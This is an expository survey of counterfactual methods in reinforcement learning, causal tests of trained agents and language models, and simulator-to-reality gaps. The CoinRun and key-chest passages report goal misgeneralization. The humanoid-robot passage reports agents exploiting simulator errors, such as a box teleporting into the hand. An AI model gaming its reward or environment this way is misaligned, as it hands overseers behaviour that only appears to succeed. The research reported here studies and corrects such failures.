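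Even in a simulator, reusing the seed doesn't guarantee a sensible comparison. Many programs draw all their random numbers from one sequence. Suppose the program draws an extra number to work out how the tyres slide when the car brakes hard. If the car brakes hard only in the second run, every later event gets a different number from the one it got in the first. A pedestrian who stepped out before may now stay on the pavement, although no rule in the program makes pedestrians respond to braking. Programmers can prevent this by giving the tyres and the pedestrians separate sequences, or by fixing the numbers for each time step in advance. Like the order in which a programmer lists the possible outcomes, these choices affect only which outcomes the program pairs together.

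### Separating an action's effect from luck

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use counterfactual outcomes to improve policy-gradient learning, in which an agent adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. The agent acts, adds up the reward that follows and compares the total with a reference value, the baseline. If the total is above the baseline, the agent makes the action more likely in that state, and if it is below, less likely. The adjustment is proportional to

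(G − b) × z

where G is the total reward after the action, b is the baseline, and z is the direction in which to change the policy to make the action more likely.

A good baseline removes luck from the comparison. Suppose hard braking is worth 1 point more than gentle braking, but traffic randomly adds or subtracts 10 points. If the agent compares separate drives, one with hard braking and one with gentle braking, the difference is 1 when the traffic is the same, but 21 or −19 when it isn't. These differences average 1, but the agent needs many drives to learn that. If both drives always have the same traffic, the difference is always 1.

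People who run simulations have long used this technique, under the name "common random numbers". Reinforcement learning researchers have also sought the same benefit without replaying a simulator. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing et al., 2018) does this for recorded episodes, but someone has to supply the rules that determine the effects of actions. *Counterfactual credit assignment in model-free reinforcement learning* (Mesnard et al., 2020) instead trains a baseline on information from after the action and penalizes it for depending on the action itself.

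REINFORCE Look Back, a method from Kim and colleagues, adds several counterfactual runs to each real one. In these, the agent chooses its actions again, but the chance events stay the same. Most experiments used groups of four, with one real run and three counterfactual ones. The baseline for each run is the average total reward of the other three, and the agent averages the resulting adjustments over the group. RLOO, an existing method, does the same with runs that each have their own chance events.

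### World models that edit what happened

An agent that can't replay its environment needs a model to simulate the alternative runs. A counterfactual world model takes the same inputs as an ordinary world model plus a transition that really occurred, and predicts what another action would have led to under the same chance events. Kim and colleagues compare the ordinary model to a program that generates pictures and the counterfactual model to one that edits them.

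Editing a real outcome can be much easier than predicting a new one. In Chrome's built-in dinosaur game, the dinosaur has to get past cacti and birds that appear at random. An ordinary world model has to predict which obstacle will come next, whereas a counterfactual model can copy the obstacle from the real frame and redraw only the dinosaur. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of paired examples needed to train a counterfactual model depends on the number of candidate models, regardless of how complicated the chance events are. An ordinary world model must also learn how likely each chance event is.

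One way to build a counterfactual model is to train a network on pairs of outcomes that share the same chance events. These pairs usually come from a simulator. The network is given one outcome and learns to predict the other. It learns whatever pairing the simulator uses, including any arbitrary choices made by the simulator's programmers.

The alternative requires only ordinary recordings of states, actions and next states. Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in small steps, to predict the next frame of the dinosaur game. Their procedure always produces the same image from the same starting noise, and the steps can be reversed to recover the noise from an image. They recovered the noise from the real next frame using the real action, then generated a new frame from that noise using a different action. These are Pearl's steps of abduction,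 action and prediction, with a neural network in place of the structural equations.

The recordings contain no pairs, so they can't show whether the network pairs outcomes as the game does. But the game places obstacles without regard to what the dinosaur does, so a correct counterfactual frame should have the same new obstacles as the real one. In the part of the screen where obstacles enter, the network's counterfactual frames differed from the real ones by an average of 2.34 on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 9.57 for an ordinary world model.

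A classifier could identify the real action from the recovered noise 98 percent of the time, when guessing would be right a third of the time, so the network had not perfectly separated chance from action. This could bias learning if the trace of the real action carried over into the predicted frames, but Kim and colleagues found no sign that it did. A classifier given the counterfactual frame identified the real action 53.4 percent of the time, no more often than one given only the previous frame and the new action.

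### A useful counterfactual can be false

The pairing of real and alternative runs doesn't have to be right if the agent only needs to improve its policy. Kim and colleagues prove that the policy adjustment is correct on average if the alternative runs are exact counterfactuals from any structural causal model that reproduces the environment's transition probabilities. Each alternative run, considered alone, is then a fair sample of what the agent's policy would produce. Its total reward also doesn't depend on the random choice that picked the real action, so using it as a baseline doesn't favour any action. A model that gets the transition probabilities wrong can still bias the adjustment.

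An agent cannot distinguish the lottery from the box game through any number of trials. Suppose it takes one action and uses a model to find the reward the other action would have earned. Under the lottery model, the two rewards are always equal, so the agent never changes its policy. Under the box model, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, so the agent changes its policy every time, but equally often in each direction. The average change is zero under both models, which is correct in either game because each action wins half of the time.

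An agent in the box game would learn most steadily with counterfactuals from the false lottery model and least steadily with those from the true model. The average squared difference between the two rewards is 0 under the lottery model and 1 under the true model. With independent runs it is 1/2, because two fair coins differ half of the time.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the pairing in RiverSwim, a standard problem in which an agent swims along a row of six positions against a current. Swimming right moves the agent right 35 percent of the time, keeps it in place 60 percent of the time and lets it drift left 5 percent of the time. Swimming left moves it left 90 percent of the time and otherwise keeps it in place. When the agent swims right from the middle of the row and moves right, swimming left would have kept it in place 29 percent of the time if the code lists the outcomes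 in the order left, stay, right, but never if the code lists "stay" first. The researchers tried all six orders and the Gumbel-max mechanism. In every case, the average adjustment pointed in almost exactly the correct direction, and the trained policies earned about the same reward.

### When shared luck helps

The choice of causal model can still affect how much the adjustments vary around their average. Kim and colleagues divide the effect of chance on the total reward into luck, which raises or lowers the total whatever the agent does, and interaction, which changes how much better one action is than another. With σ_luck and σ_inter as the sizes of these two parts and m runs in a group, their method is guaranteed to vary no more than RLOO if

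σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) × σ_inter

For groups of four, sharing the chance events is guaranteed to reduce the variance only when luck is at least about 3.8 times as large as the interaction, though it often helps below that level. In a small test problem, the variance was the same with or without sharing when luck was 1.58 times the interaction. Sharing made the variance 3.45 times as large when there was no luck and reduced it by 65 percent when luck was three times the interaction.

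Larger groups don't remove the problem, because every run in a group shares the same chance events. If those events happen to favour an action that is usually bad, all the comparisons in the group will favour it. Only more real runs, with new chance events, can correct this.

The benefit was largest in a task where the score depended mostly on random noise. The agent sees a number between −10 and 10 and must pick the same number, but noise shifts its pick before scoring. If the agent picks 3 and the shifted result is 40, the noise was 37, so a pick of 5 would have given 42. When the noise had a standard deviation of 60, RLOO's adjustments had about 45 times the variance of those made with exact counterfactuals. After 10 million interactions, the agent with exact counterfactuals averaged −25.5 points per round and the RLOO agent −56.9. A perfect agent would average 0, and one that picked at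 random about −73. An agent with a learned counterfactual model did about as well as the one with exact counterfactuals.

In another task, up to 60 agents picked numbers at the same time and shared one reward, so the other agents' choices were part of each agent's luck. With 60 agents, computing exact counterfactuals for all of them took 181 interactions per update. Mesnard's method did better than exact counterfactuals for the same number of interactions. Learned counterfactual models needed only one interaction per update, and agents using them did better than agents using Mesnard's method.

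Kim and colleagues altered the dinosaur game so that some obstacles required a jump, some required ducking and others required the dinosaur to stand still. Averaged over fifteen training runs, the results were:

| Source of the alternative runs | Obstacles hit | Decisions survived |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, independent chance events | 7.3% | 103.6 |
| Simulator, shared chance events | 3.3% | 113.9 |
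| Ordinary world model | 7.9% | 97.5 |
| Counterfactual world model | 3.8% | 109.0 |

The difference in a typical run is probably smaller than the difference between these averages. The standard deviation of the collision rate across training runs was about 14 percentage points for both methods with independent chance events, which suggests that a few failed runs account for much of the gap. The standard deviation was about 1 point or less for the methods with shared chance events, so their main advantage here may be reliability. PPO, a widely used algorithm without counterfactuals, also hit only 3.3 percent of the obstacles.

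Training with the counterfactual model was also slow, taking 75 minutes per 100 updates, about ten times as long as training with the simulator. The model therefore makes most sense where real trials are more expensive than computing.

Counterfactual baselines can also help with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action led to a reward. In one task, an agent must pick up a key and later use it to open a door to a treasure, with unrelated random rewards in between. Agents with a counterfactual model succeeded about as often as PPO (98.2 and 98.1 percent of the time). In another task, the rewards for several decisions arrived late and mixed together. Agents with a counterfactual model almost always succeeded, while RLOO succeeded 82 percent of the time.

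### Recording the action an agent was about to take

Bareinboim and colleagues propose a different method, counterfactual randomisation, which uses real trials and needs neither a simulator nor a world model. It records the action the agent was about to take before picking an action at random.

They illustrate it with a version of the casino problem. A gambler arrives at one of two neighbouring slot machines, one flashing and the other quiet, and can stay or switch to the other. Sober gamblers prefer the quiet machine and drunk gamblers the flashing one, though they don't realise that this influences them. The casino's machines use cameras to tell who is drunk, and set the chance of winning accordingly:

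| Gambler | Arrives at | Natural choice | Wins if staying | Wins if switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Quiet machine | Stay | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Flashing machine | Switch | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Quiet machine | Switch | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Flashing machine | Stay | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 10, 10, 20 and 20 percent of the time in them, an average of 15 percent. The law requires at least 30 percent, so state inspectors recruit gamblers and pick each one's machine at random. Staying wins (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30 percent of the time, and so does switching. The casino passes the inspection, and the trial gives no reason to prefer either choice. Standard bandit algorithms do no better than guessing here, because they also compare only these two averages.

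Suppose that the inspectors had recorded what each gambler was about to do before picking the machine. They could then have divided the same results by intention:

| | Wins if staying | Wins if switching |
|---|---|---|
| Was about to stay | 15% | 45% |
| Was about to switch | 45% | 15% |

A gambler who was about to stay is either sober at a quiet machine or drunk at a flashing one. Staying wins 10 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second, while switching wins 50 and 40 percent. The best policy is to do the opposite of what one was about to do, which wins 45 percent of the time. The ordinary trial did not reveal this policy because it mixed gamblers who were about to stay with gamblers who were about to switch. Half of the gamblers assigned to stay were about to stay anyway and won 15 percent of the time, while the other half won 45 percent, for an average of 30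 percent.

The inspectors could have found an equally good policy by recording who was drunk and which machine was flashing, but only if they had known that both mattered. A gambler's intention contains the necessary information even if nobody knows what produced it.

Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a learning algorithm by running a separate bandit learner for each intended action. Once an intention is recorded, the algorithm uses it like any other observation, though they argue that it is different because an ordinary experiment discards it and replaces it with the assigned action. This is a good reason to record the intention before randomising. Recording intentions also requires more experimenting, since an agent with ten actions has 100 combinations of intended and actual action to try. If people change their minds while deliberating, the relevant intention is the last one they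 have before acting.

The method has no advantage when no hidden factor influences both the intention and the outcome, as when all of a program's inputs are recorded. Intentions are more useful when a person with private information proposes an action and a program makes the final decision. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a shop's inventory system takes account of what the manager intended to order. Following the manager's intention earns an average of 0.1 per step, and doing the opposite earns 0.9. A fully automatic system that ignored the manager would lose this information.

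### How much causal knowledge these methods require

The box game shows that an agent can learn well from false counterfactuals, so good performance doesn't confirm that the counterfactuals were true. The shared-luck method estimates which actions yield more reward on average, which enough independent trials would also show. In the dinosaur game, the finished policy chooses actions from recent frames without using the counterfactual model.

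The counterfactual model is more likely than the policy to contain causal knowledge. To redraw the dinosaur but not the cacti, the network must somehow separate what an action changes from what it doesn't. But the redrawing worked partly because the real frame showed the chance events. Kim and colleagues point out that some chance events stay hidden, such as the result of a gamble the agent didn't take. In those cases, the real outcome may reveal little about what would have happened under the other action.

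Predictions from counterfactual randomisation are easier to test. If the casino keeps its settings, the next gamblers who are about to stay should win 45 percent of the time if they switch. This prediction belongs to the counterfactual layer of Pearl's hierarchy because it concerns people who would naturally have done something else. In Schulte and Poupart's terms, it is a what-if query because it doesn't use the outcome. A hindsight query does use the outcome, and recording intentions isn't enough to answer it exactly. Suppose a gambler was about to stay, stayed and lost, and we want to know the chance that switching would have won. Of every 100 gamblers about to stay, 15 would win by staying and 45 would win by switching, so between 30 and 45 of the 85 who would lose by staying would win by switching. The chance for this gambler is therefore between 35 and 53 percent, and repeating the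 experiment with more gamblers would not narrow that range.

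## What tests of trained agents show about their causal knowledge

An agent's score in the environment where it trained is weak evidence of causal knowledge. An agent that rarely hits obstacles in the dinosaur game may have learned what causes collisions, or only to jump when the screen looks a certain way. Researchers have therefore tested trained agents in situations where an agent that knows the causes would behave differently from one that knows only which actions usually lead to reward.

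### Training on thousands of small causal systems

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) used model-free reinforcement learning to train a small neural network with a memory. Every episode presented a new system of five variables. Each variable could raise, lower or have no effect on each later one, which allows 59,049 different systems. The researchers always hid one variable, which could act as a confounder.

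The agent had four steps to gather information. The environment then set one visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent picked a variable and received that variable's value as its reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and an agent that only avoids the variable set to −5 earns about 0. To earn more, an agent has to work out how the change affects the other variables.

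The researchers froze the network's weights after training and tested it on 408 systems it had not encountered. Anything it learned about a test system had to come from the four steps of the test episode.

In the observational test, the agent gathered information without changing anything, by naming a variable and seeing a case in which it happened to equal 5. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the agent's reward with the best a learner could earn knowing every correlation in the system but nothing about causes. Such a learner would expect a storm after someone moved a barometer's needle by hand. The trained agent earned more than this learner (p = 0.00006), but only when the environment set a variable that had a cause within the system, which is when seeing a variable's value and setting it lead to different predictions.

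The agent learned this difference from training in which its reward always depended on an intervention, not from observation alone. It therefore had many chances to find out that setting a variable gives no information about that variable's causes. In the test, it applied this lesson to new systems that it could only observe.

In the interventional test, the agent could set variables to 5 itself. Overall, it did slightly better than the agent that only observed, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.06). It did clearly better when the hidden variable confounded the one that the environment set (p = 0.00001), where observation is generally not enough. The agent also earned more reward than one that intervened at random, so it had learned which experiments were useful.

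The test set consisted of twelve randomly chosen systems and every version of them with the variables reordered. These systems had the same number of variables, possible effect strengths and amount of noise as the training systems. The experiment therefore shows that reward can teach a network a method for finding causes within one narrow family of systems. Dasgupta and colleagues found similar results with six variables and with nonlinear effects.

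### Hindsight questions

In their last test, the agent had to answer a counterfactual question by picking the variable that would have been highest on the previous step if the intervention had been different and the background noise the same. The noise was small, so it mattered mainly when two variables would otherwise have tied. In those cases, but not in the others, the agent earned more reward than one that faced fresh noise. We would expect this pattern if the agent had inferred the noise from what it saw.

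This result is consistent with the finding that ordinary trials can't distinguish the lottery from the box game, because in this experiment the simulator reused the noise during training and rewarded the agent for correct hindsight answers. The agent could therefore learn how the outcomes of different actions are related, which ordinary trials don't reveal.

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, obtained a similar result without any trial and error. They trained small networks, including some of the type used for language models, on series of number pairs that follow the rule y = βx + u. β stays the same throughout a series, while the noise u is new for each pair. The network must then predict what y would have been in one of the pairs if x had been different. If β is 2 and the pair is (3, 7), the noise was 1, so y would have been 11 with x = 5. The network has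 to infer β from the other pairs.

The networks' errors shrank as they saw more pairs, and the best network came close to the optimum. More varied training also reduced the errors. A network without attention layers, which copy information from earlier in the input, did no better than always guessing the average.

Miller and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning is possible whenever x and y together determine the noise. The lottery and the box game meet this condition because the action and the reward reveal how the coin landed. But the network also has to learn how the noise produces the outcome, which it did from examples with correct counterfactual answers. A network trained only on lotteries would presumably answer every question about the other box incorrectly.

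### The coin at the end of the level

Dasgupta's agent trained on systems that varied in the respect the researchers tested. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained without such variation. They played CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. The agents trained on a large variety of levels, but the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. Touching it earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points.

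An agent could not reach the end without reaching the coin, however freely it explored, so its experience could not show which of the two earned the points. Similarly, the recommender system could not distinguish relevant articles from clickbait.

When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5 percent, so the trained agent picked up most of its coins by accident. The trained agent's small advantage may be due to its skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind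 it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. When they let it pass through the wall, it kept going all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

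Agents went for the coin much more reliably if it was in a random place in just 2 percent of their training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find coins elsewhere.

But a little variation in training isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner. When they spread the cheese over a larger area around it, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. In another game, agents collected keys and earned points only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed this ratio. In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half the keys.

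In the key game, the agents earned points from chests and none from keys during training, so a lack of evidence can't fully explain their failure. Collecting every key was a good policy while keys were scarce, and the agents had little reason to learn anything more precise. All these agents could predict or exploit the effects of their own movements well enough to play skilfully, but they had not learned what caused the reward, or at least their policies did not use that knowledge.

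### Learning to experiment by imitation

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an agent needs to act during training at all to gain causal knowledge. The agents were trained only to imitate the recorded actions of an expert program. The expert intervened on each of five variables in turn, worked out how they were connected, and then chose the best way to raise a particular variable. In the recordings, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly.

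The agents then acted for themselves in systems where D had a strong influence on E, and earned close to the maximum reward. Their choices matched the expert's more often than those of simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant, and the agents correctly experimented on combinations they had never seen the expert test. They could also apply what they had learned from linear systems to nonlinear ones.

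An agent can therefore learn how to experiment without experimenting during training. But the expert had to intervene to produce the results in the recordings. Schulte and Poupart say that a learner can rely on someone else's actions if it receives the observations on which those actions were based, as these agents did. The agents still had to intervene in each new system, because observing it was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents with active training will generally develop more reliable strategies.

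One of their other experiments suggests that explanations could remedy the CoinRun problem by supplying information missing from the rewards. The rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only the shape. When the researchers later made each object unique in a different feature, these agents tended to choose the one with the unique shape. Agents whose explanations mentioned colour or texture followed those features instead.

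Language models learn from text full of people's experiments and explanations. Lampinen and colleagues gave a language model four written examples of experiments that tested which feature of some objects mattered. The model could then find the relevant feature in a new case, even when that feature had not mattered in any example, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

### Children, adults and artificial agents

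Psychologists use a "blicket detector", a machine that turns on when certain objects are on it, to study how people find causes. Under an OR rule, any one of these objects turns the machine on, while under an AND rule, all of them must be on it together.

Children are good at exploring such machines. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kosoy and colleagues in which children's experiments efficiently ruled out wrong hypotheses. Kosoy and colleagues also tested artificial agents. According to Lampinen and colleagues, those that learned by imitation did poorly, and another type that learned from recordings did somewhat better, but only when forced to explore. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a study in which deep reinforcement learning agents learned the causal structures they met in training but failed with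 new ones. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of how the agents learned, since even young children have years of experience with objects and machines.

Samiei and colleagues tested adults and language models on a machine of this kind. There were four objects, two of which mattered, and participants could test any combination for as long as they liked. They then had to identify the two objects and say whether the rule was AND or OR. The numbers who got everything right were:

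| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. However, its 24 attempts at each rule used only six different pairs of objects, so they are weaker evidence than results from 24 different people. The AND rule is harder because when two objects together turn on the machine, either one might have been enough alone. Adults used an average of 9.6 tests for the AND rule and 6.4 for the OR rule.

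Another group of adults watched the tests that the active participants had chosen and saw the results. With the AND rule, 45 percent of the watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69 percent of the active participants. Both groups had the same evidence, so the active group's advantage can't have come from avoiding confounders. People seem to make better use of results when they have chosen the tests to answer their own questions. Lampinen's imitation agents show that this doesn't have to be true of artificial learners.

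### Language models as experimenters

Modern language models first learn by predicting text and are often trained further with rewards, so we can't credit trial and error alone for their abilities. But they are the agents people most often ask to do research, and several tests from 2026 examine whether they can find causes by experiment.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a limited budget to find the direct causes of an outcome. The variables had meaningless names, so the models could not rely on what they had read about similar systems. Finding a direct effect can require changing one variable while holding others fixed, as with the birth control pill and thrombosis.

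Many models rarely or never ran controlled experiments of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the researchers gave it the results of controlled experiments, and in 9 when they gave it the same amount of data from uncontrolled ones. A budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17 to 78 percent, but it still ran a controlled experiment in only 15 percent of its attempts.

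GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes in all its test systems. Two other models also ran controlled experiments unprompted and succeeded in 60 and 53 percent of their systems. Liu and colleagues then gave a written five-step procedure to three models that had never run a controlled experiment. All three began running them, with success rates of 87, 73 and 40 percent. A simple statistical program that tested each possible cause while holding the others fixed succeeded in 299 of 300 trials at the benchmark's standard budget.

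Other tests, mostly of older models, had less encouraging results. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) asked agents to draw a system's whole causal graph, and penalised both missing and invented arrows. A classical algorithm scored 42.7 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9, about the same as a randomly drawn graph. Deb and colleagues regard these results as a check of their benchmark, which they plan to recalibrate. *CausalGame* (2026) tests agents in games with misleading data, such as one where they see only the drones that survived. None of the agents showed reliable causal thinking, although some got high scores by luck.

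### Repairing a system without finding the fault

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language model agents can correct the effects of a fault without knowing its cause. They simulated networks of 20 genes. Each network had one hidden fault that made some of the organism's visible traits abnormal. The agent could run up to 31 experiments. It had to predict the effects of new combinations of interventions and name the fault before it could try to restore the traits.

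The table gives average scores for three of the models and two simple programs. An agent got half marks for a diagnosis that named the right part but the wrong type of fault.

| | Predictions | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 15% | 40% |
| Program that tests every gene | 93% | 10% | 65% |
| Program that runs no experiments | 40% | 8% | 20% |

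All seven models tested were better at repair than at diagnosis. Changing a gene further along the network could often compensate for the fault. Good predictions also didn't guarantee a good diagnosis. The program that tested every gene predicted new combinations better than any of the models, partly because its designers had given it the general form of the equations, but it was little better at finding the fault than a program that ran no experiments.

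Experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms in the full study. Where experiments could rule out at least one wrong explanation, agents ran such an experiment in 91 percent of sessions, but then named the right fault only 30 percent of the time. Gogleva and colleagues also gave the models complete records of earlier experiments and two possible faults to choose between. The models chose correctly 88 to 100 percent of the time when they were given the predicted result of every experiment under each fault, but only 51 to 74 percent of the time when they had to work out those predictions themselves.

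Liu and colleagues, by contrast, attribute 94.5 percent of their agents' errors to poor experiments. The figure is partly a result of their scoring, which can't count an error as misinterpretation if the agent never collected the evidence. The tasks also differ. A controlled experiment in Liu's systems reveals a direct effect almost immediately, whereas an agent in Gogleva's must work out how a fault would spread through a network of genes.

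*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between repair and explanation with more recent models. Agents had 15 experiments to repair a failing production system with about 25 controls. GPT-6 Astra recommended a working repair in about 53 percent of cases, and in 43 percent it also adequately explained the causes. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. When two independent causes each accounted for part of the problem, no model succeeded in more than 6 percent of cases.

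A simple program ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, tried them out, and did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra at finding repairs. The program could not explain the causes well, so success at repair in this test requires little more than systematic trial and error.

Asking an agent for a diagnosis is therefore a better test of its causal knowledge than counting its repairs, but the agent can still guess correctly. In one of Liu's comparisons, the two weakest models collected enough evidence to settle only 2 and 5 percent of the possible causes, yet they named exactly the right causes in 13 and 33 percent of systems. Examiners can detect such guesses by checking whether an agent's experiments support its answer.

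An agent like the one in CoinRun can't give a diagnosis, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned. They need to find two explanations that fit its behaviour in training equally well, then change the environment so that the explanations predict different actions. As in Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent must not practise under the new conditions first, or it could learn what works there. Researchers also need to know how well an agent would do without the causal knowledge being tested, which is why the program that always moved right was a useful comparison in CoinRun.

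Each such test covers only the relation the researchers change. In the earlier example, disconnecting the ice warning lamp would show whether a driving agent can respond to ice without the lamp, but not whether the agent knows that frost causes ice.

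## Whether causal knowledge learned in a simulator holds outside it

An agent can know exactly what its actions do in a driving simulator and still be wrong about what they do on a real road. Philosophers disagree about what simulations alone can teach us about the world. Engineers know that their simulators contain errors and need to find out how much those errors matter.

### How small errors add up

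The simulation lemma is the standard bound on how much a policy's value can differ between a simulator and reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma and prove a tighter version. The lemma applies to a fixed policy in two environments with the same states and actions. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ reduces later rewards, so a policy's total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ).

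To measure the simulator's error in one state, we compare the probability of each possible next state in the simulator and in reality, and add up the absolute differences. This sum is the L1 distance. Let ε be its largest value in any state, whatever the agent does there. If the simulator's rewards are correct, the policy's two values differ by at most

γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 4.95 points out of a possible 100.

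An L1 distance of 0.001 means that the simulator misplaces 0.0005 of the probability, because the distance counts each misplaced bit twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added. For example, a simulated car might earn 1 point per step forever, while the real car does the same but has a 1 in 2,000 chance on each step of breaking down for good. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 in effect looks about 100 steps ahead, and the real car has roughly a 5 percent chance of breaking down in that time. The real car's exact value is 95.28 points, compared with 100 for the simulated car. Lobel and Parr prove that this gap of 4.72 points is the largest that an error of this size can cause.

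The older formula is close to the exact limit here, but it overstates the limit for large errors because it counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. With ε = 0.1, it allows a gap of 495 points when the maximum value is 100, while the exact limit is 83. The gap can be especially large in long tasks. If γ rises to 0.999, an error of 0.001 can produce a gap of a third of the maximum value.

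An agent that picks the best policy in the simulator can lose twice as much as the simulator's error on a single policy. If the simulator's score is 4.72 points too low for the policy that is really best and 4.72 points too high for another, the agent could choose a policy that is about 9.4 points worse.

Many simulator errors don't change the value the simulator gives a policy. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the next image badly, but it gives every policy the right value if the static never affects the reward.

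### Why agents find the errors

The opposite case, a simulator that is accurate almost everywhere but overestimates reward in one place, is more dangerous. A reward-seeking agent returns to states where the simulator overestimates reward and avoids states where it underestimates reward.

A simulator's average accuracy offers little protection against errors that an agent can exploit, as in the earlier example of a car that speeds up when it scrapes a wall. If human drivers scrape a wall once in 10,000 steps, the simulator will look nearly perfect when compared with recorded driving. But an agent that gains speed from scraping will do it on every lap, so it will encounter the error far more often than human drivers do.

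In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 16.5 hours of recordings of a humanoid robot and used the network as a simulator. The agent's task was to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In one simulated run, the agent moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it without being touched.

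The researchers then ran these cheating policies on the real robot, where the tricks failed, and trained the simulator further on the results. They did this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of new data. An agent trained in the corrected simulator lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

Dann and colleagues give a theoretical reason to search for faults in this way. They prove that finding the policy whose simulated value is most misleading can be treated as a reinforcement learning problem. The agent earns reward for reaching transitions that the simulator gets wrong, but someone has to compare those transitions with real ones.

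### Wrong numbers and missing causes

A wrong parameter, where an equation in the simulator includes the right causes but the wrong number, is much easier to correct than some other errors. A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in about 29 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.7, but needs about 51 metres if it is 0.4. Similarly, if the real brakes respond a tenth of a second later than the simulated ones, the car travels another 2 metres. Engineers can measure some real stops and adjust the friction coefficient and the delay until the simulated stops match, a procedure called system identification.

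A simulator has the wrong structure if an equation leaves out a cause. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) mentions batteries, which simulators rarely model. A robot's motors get weaker as the battery's voltage falls, and the voltage falls when the motors work hard. Suppose a motor delivers 20 units of torque on a full battery and 16 on a low one. If the simulator treats torque as a constant, engineers might fit a value of 18, which is wrong in both conditions. The agent also can't learn to save power, whatever the constant, because working the simulated motor hard now doesn't weaken it later.

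Aljalbout and colleagues warn that system identification may not work when a simulator's basic assumptions are wrong. Engineers can instead train a network on the differences between simulated and real results and use it to correct the simulator's output. This can capture effects that nobody has written equations for, but the corrections are reliable only in conditions similar to those where the engineers collected real data.

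### Carrying an effect from one setting to another

A simulator can also have the right physics but the wrong mix of conditions, such as too little rain. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when experiments in one setting and passive observations in a second are enough to work out an action's effect in the second. They call such an effect transportable. Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York, where the population is older.

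The same method works for a driving simulator. Let hard braking prevent a collision in 95 percent of simulated emergencies on dry roads and 60 percent on wet ones. If 80 percent of the simulated emergencies happen on dry roads, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

In the city where the car will drive, only 30 percent of emergencies happen on dry roads. Re-weighting the two simulated rates gives

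0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705

In general, if z is the road condition and an asterisk marks the city's probabilities,

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where the sum is over all values of z. The formula allows the weather to differ between the two settings, but braking on a given surface must have the same effect in both. If the simulated tyres grip wet asphalt too well, the figure of 60 percent is wrong for the city, and re-weighting it doesn't help. An agent that can see whether the road is wet needs no re-weighting to choose between braking and swerving at that moment, since it already has separate estimates for each surface.

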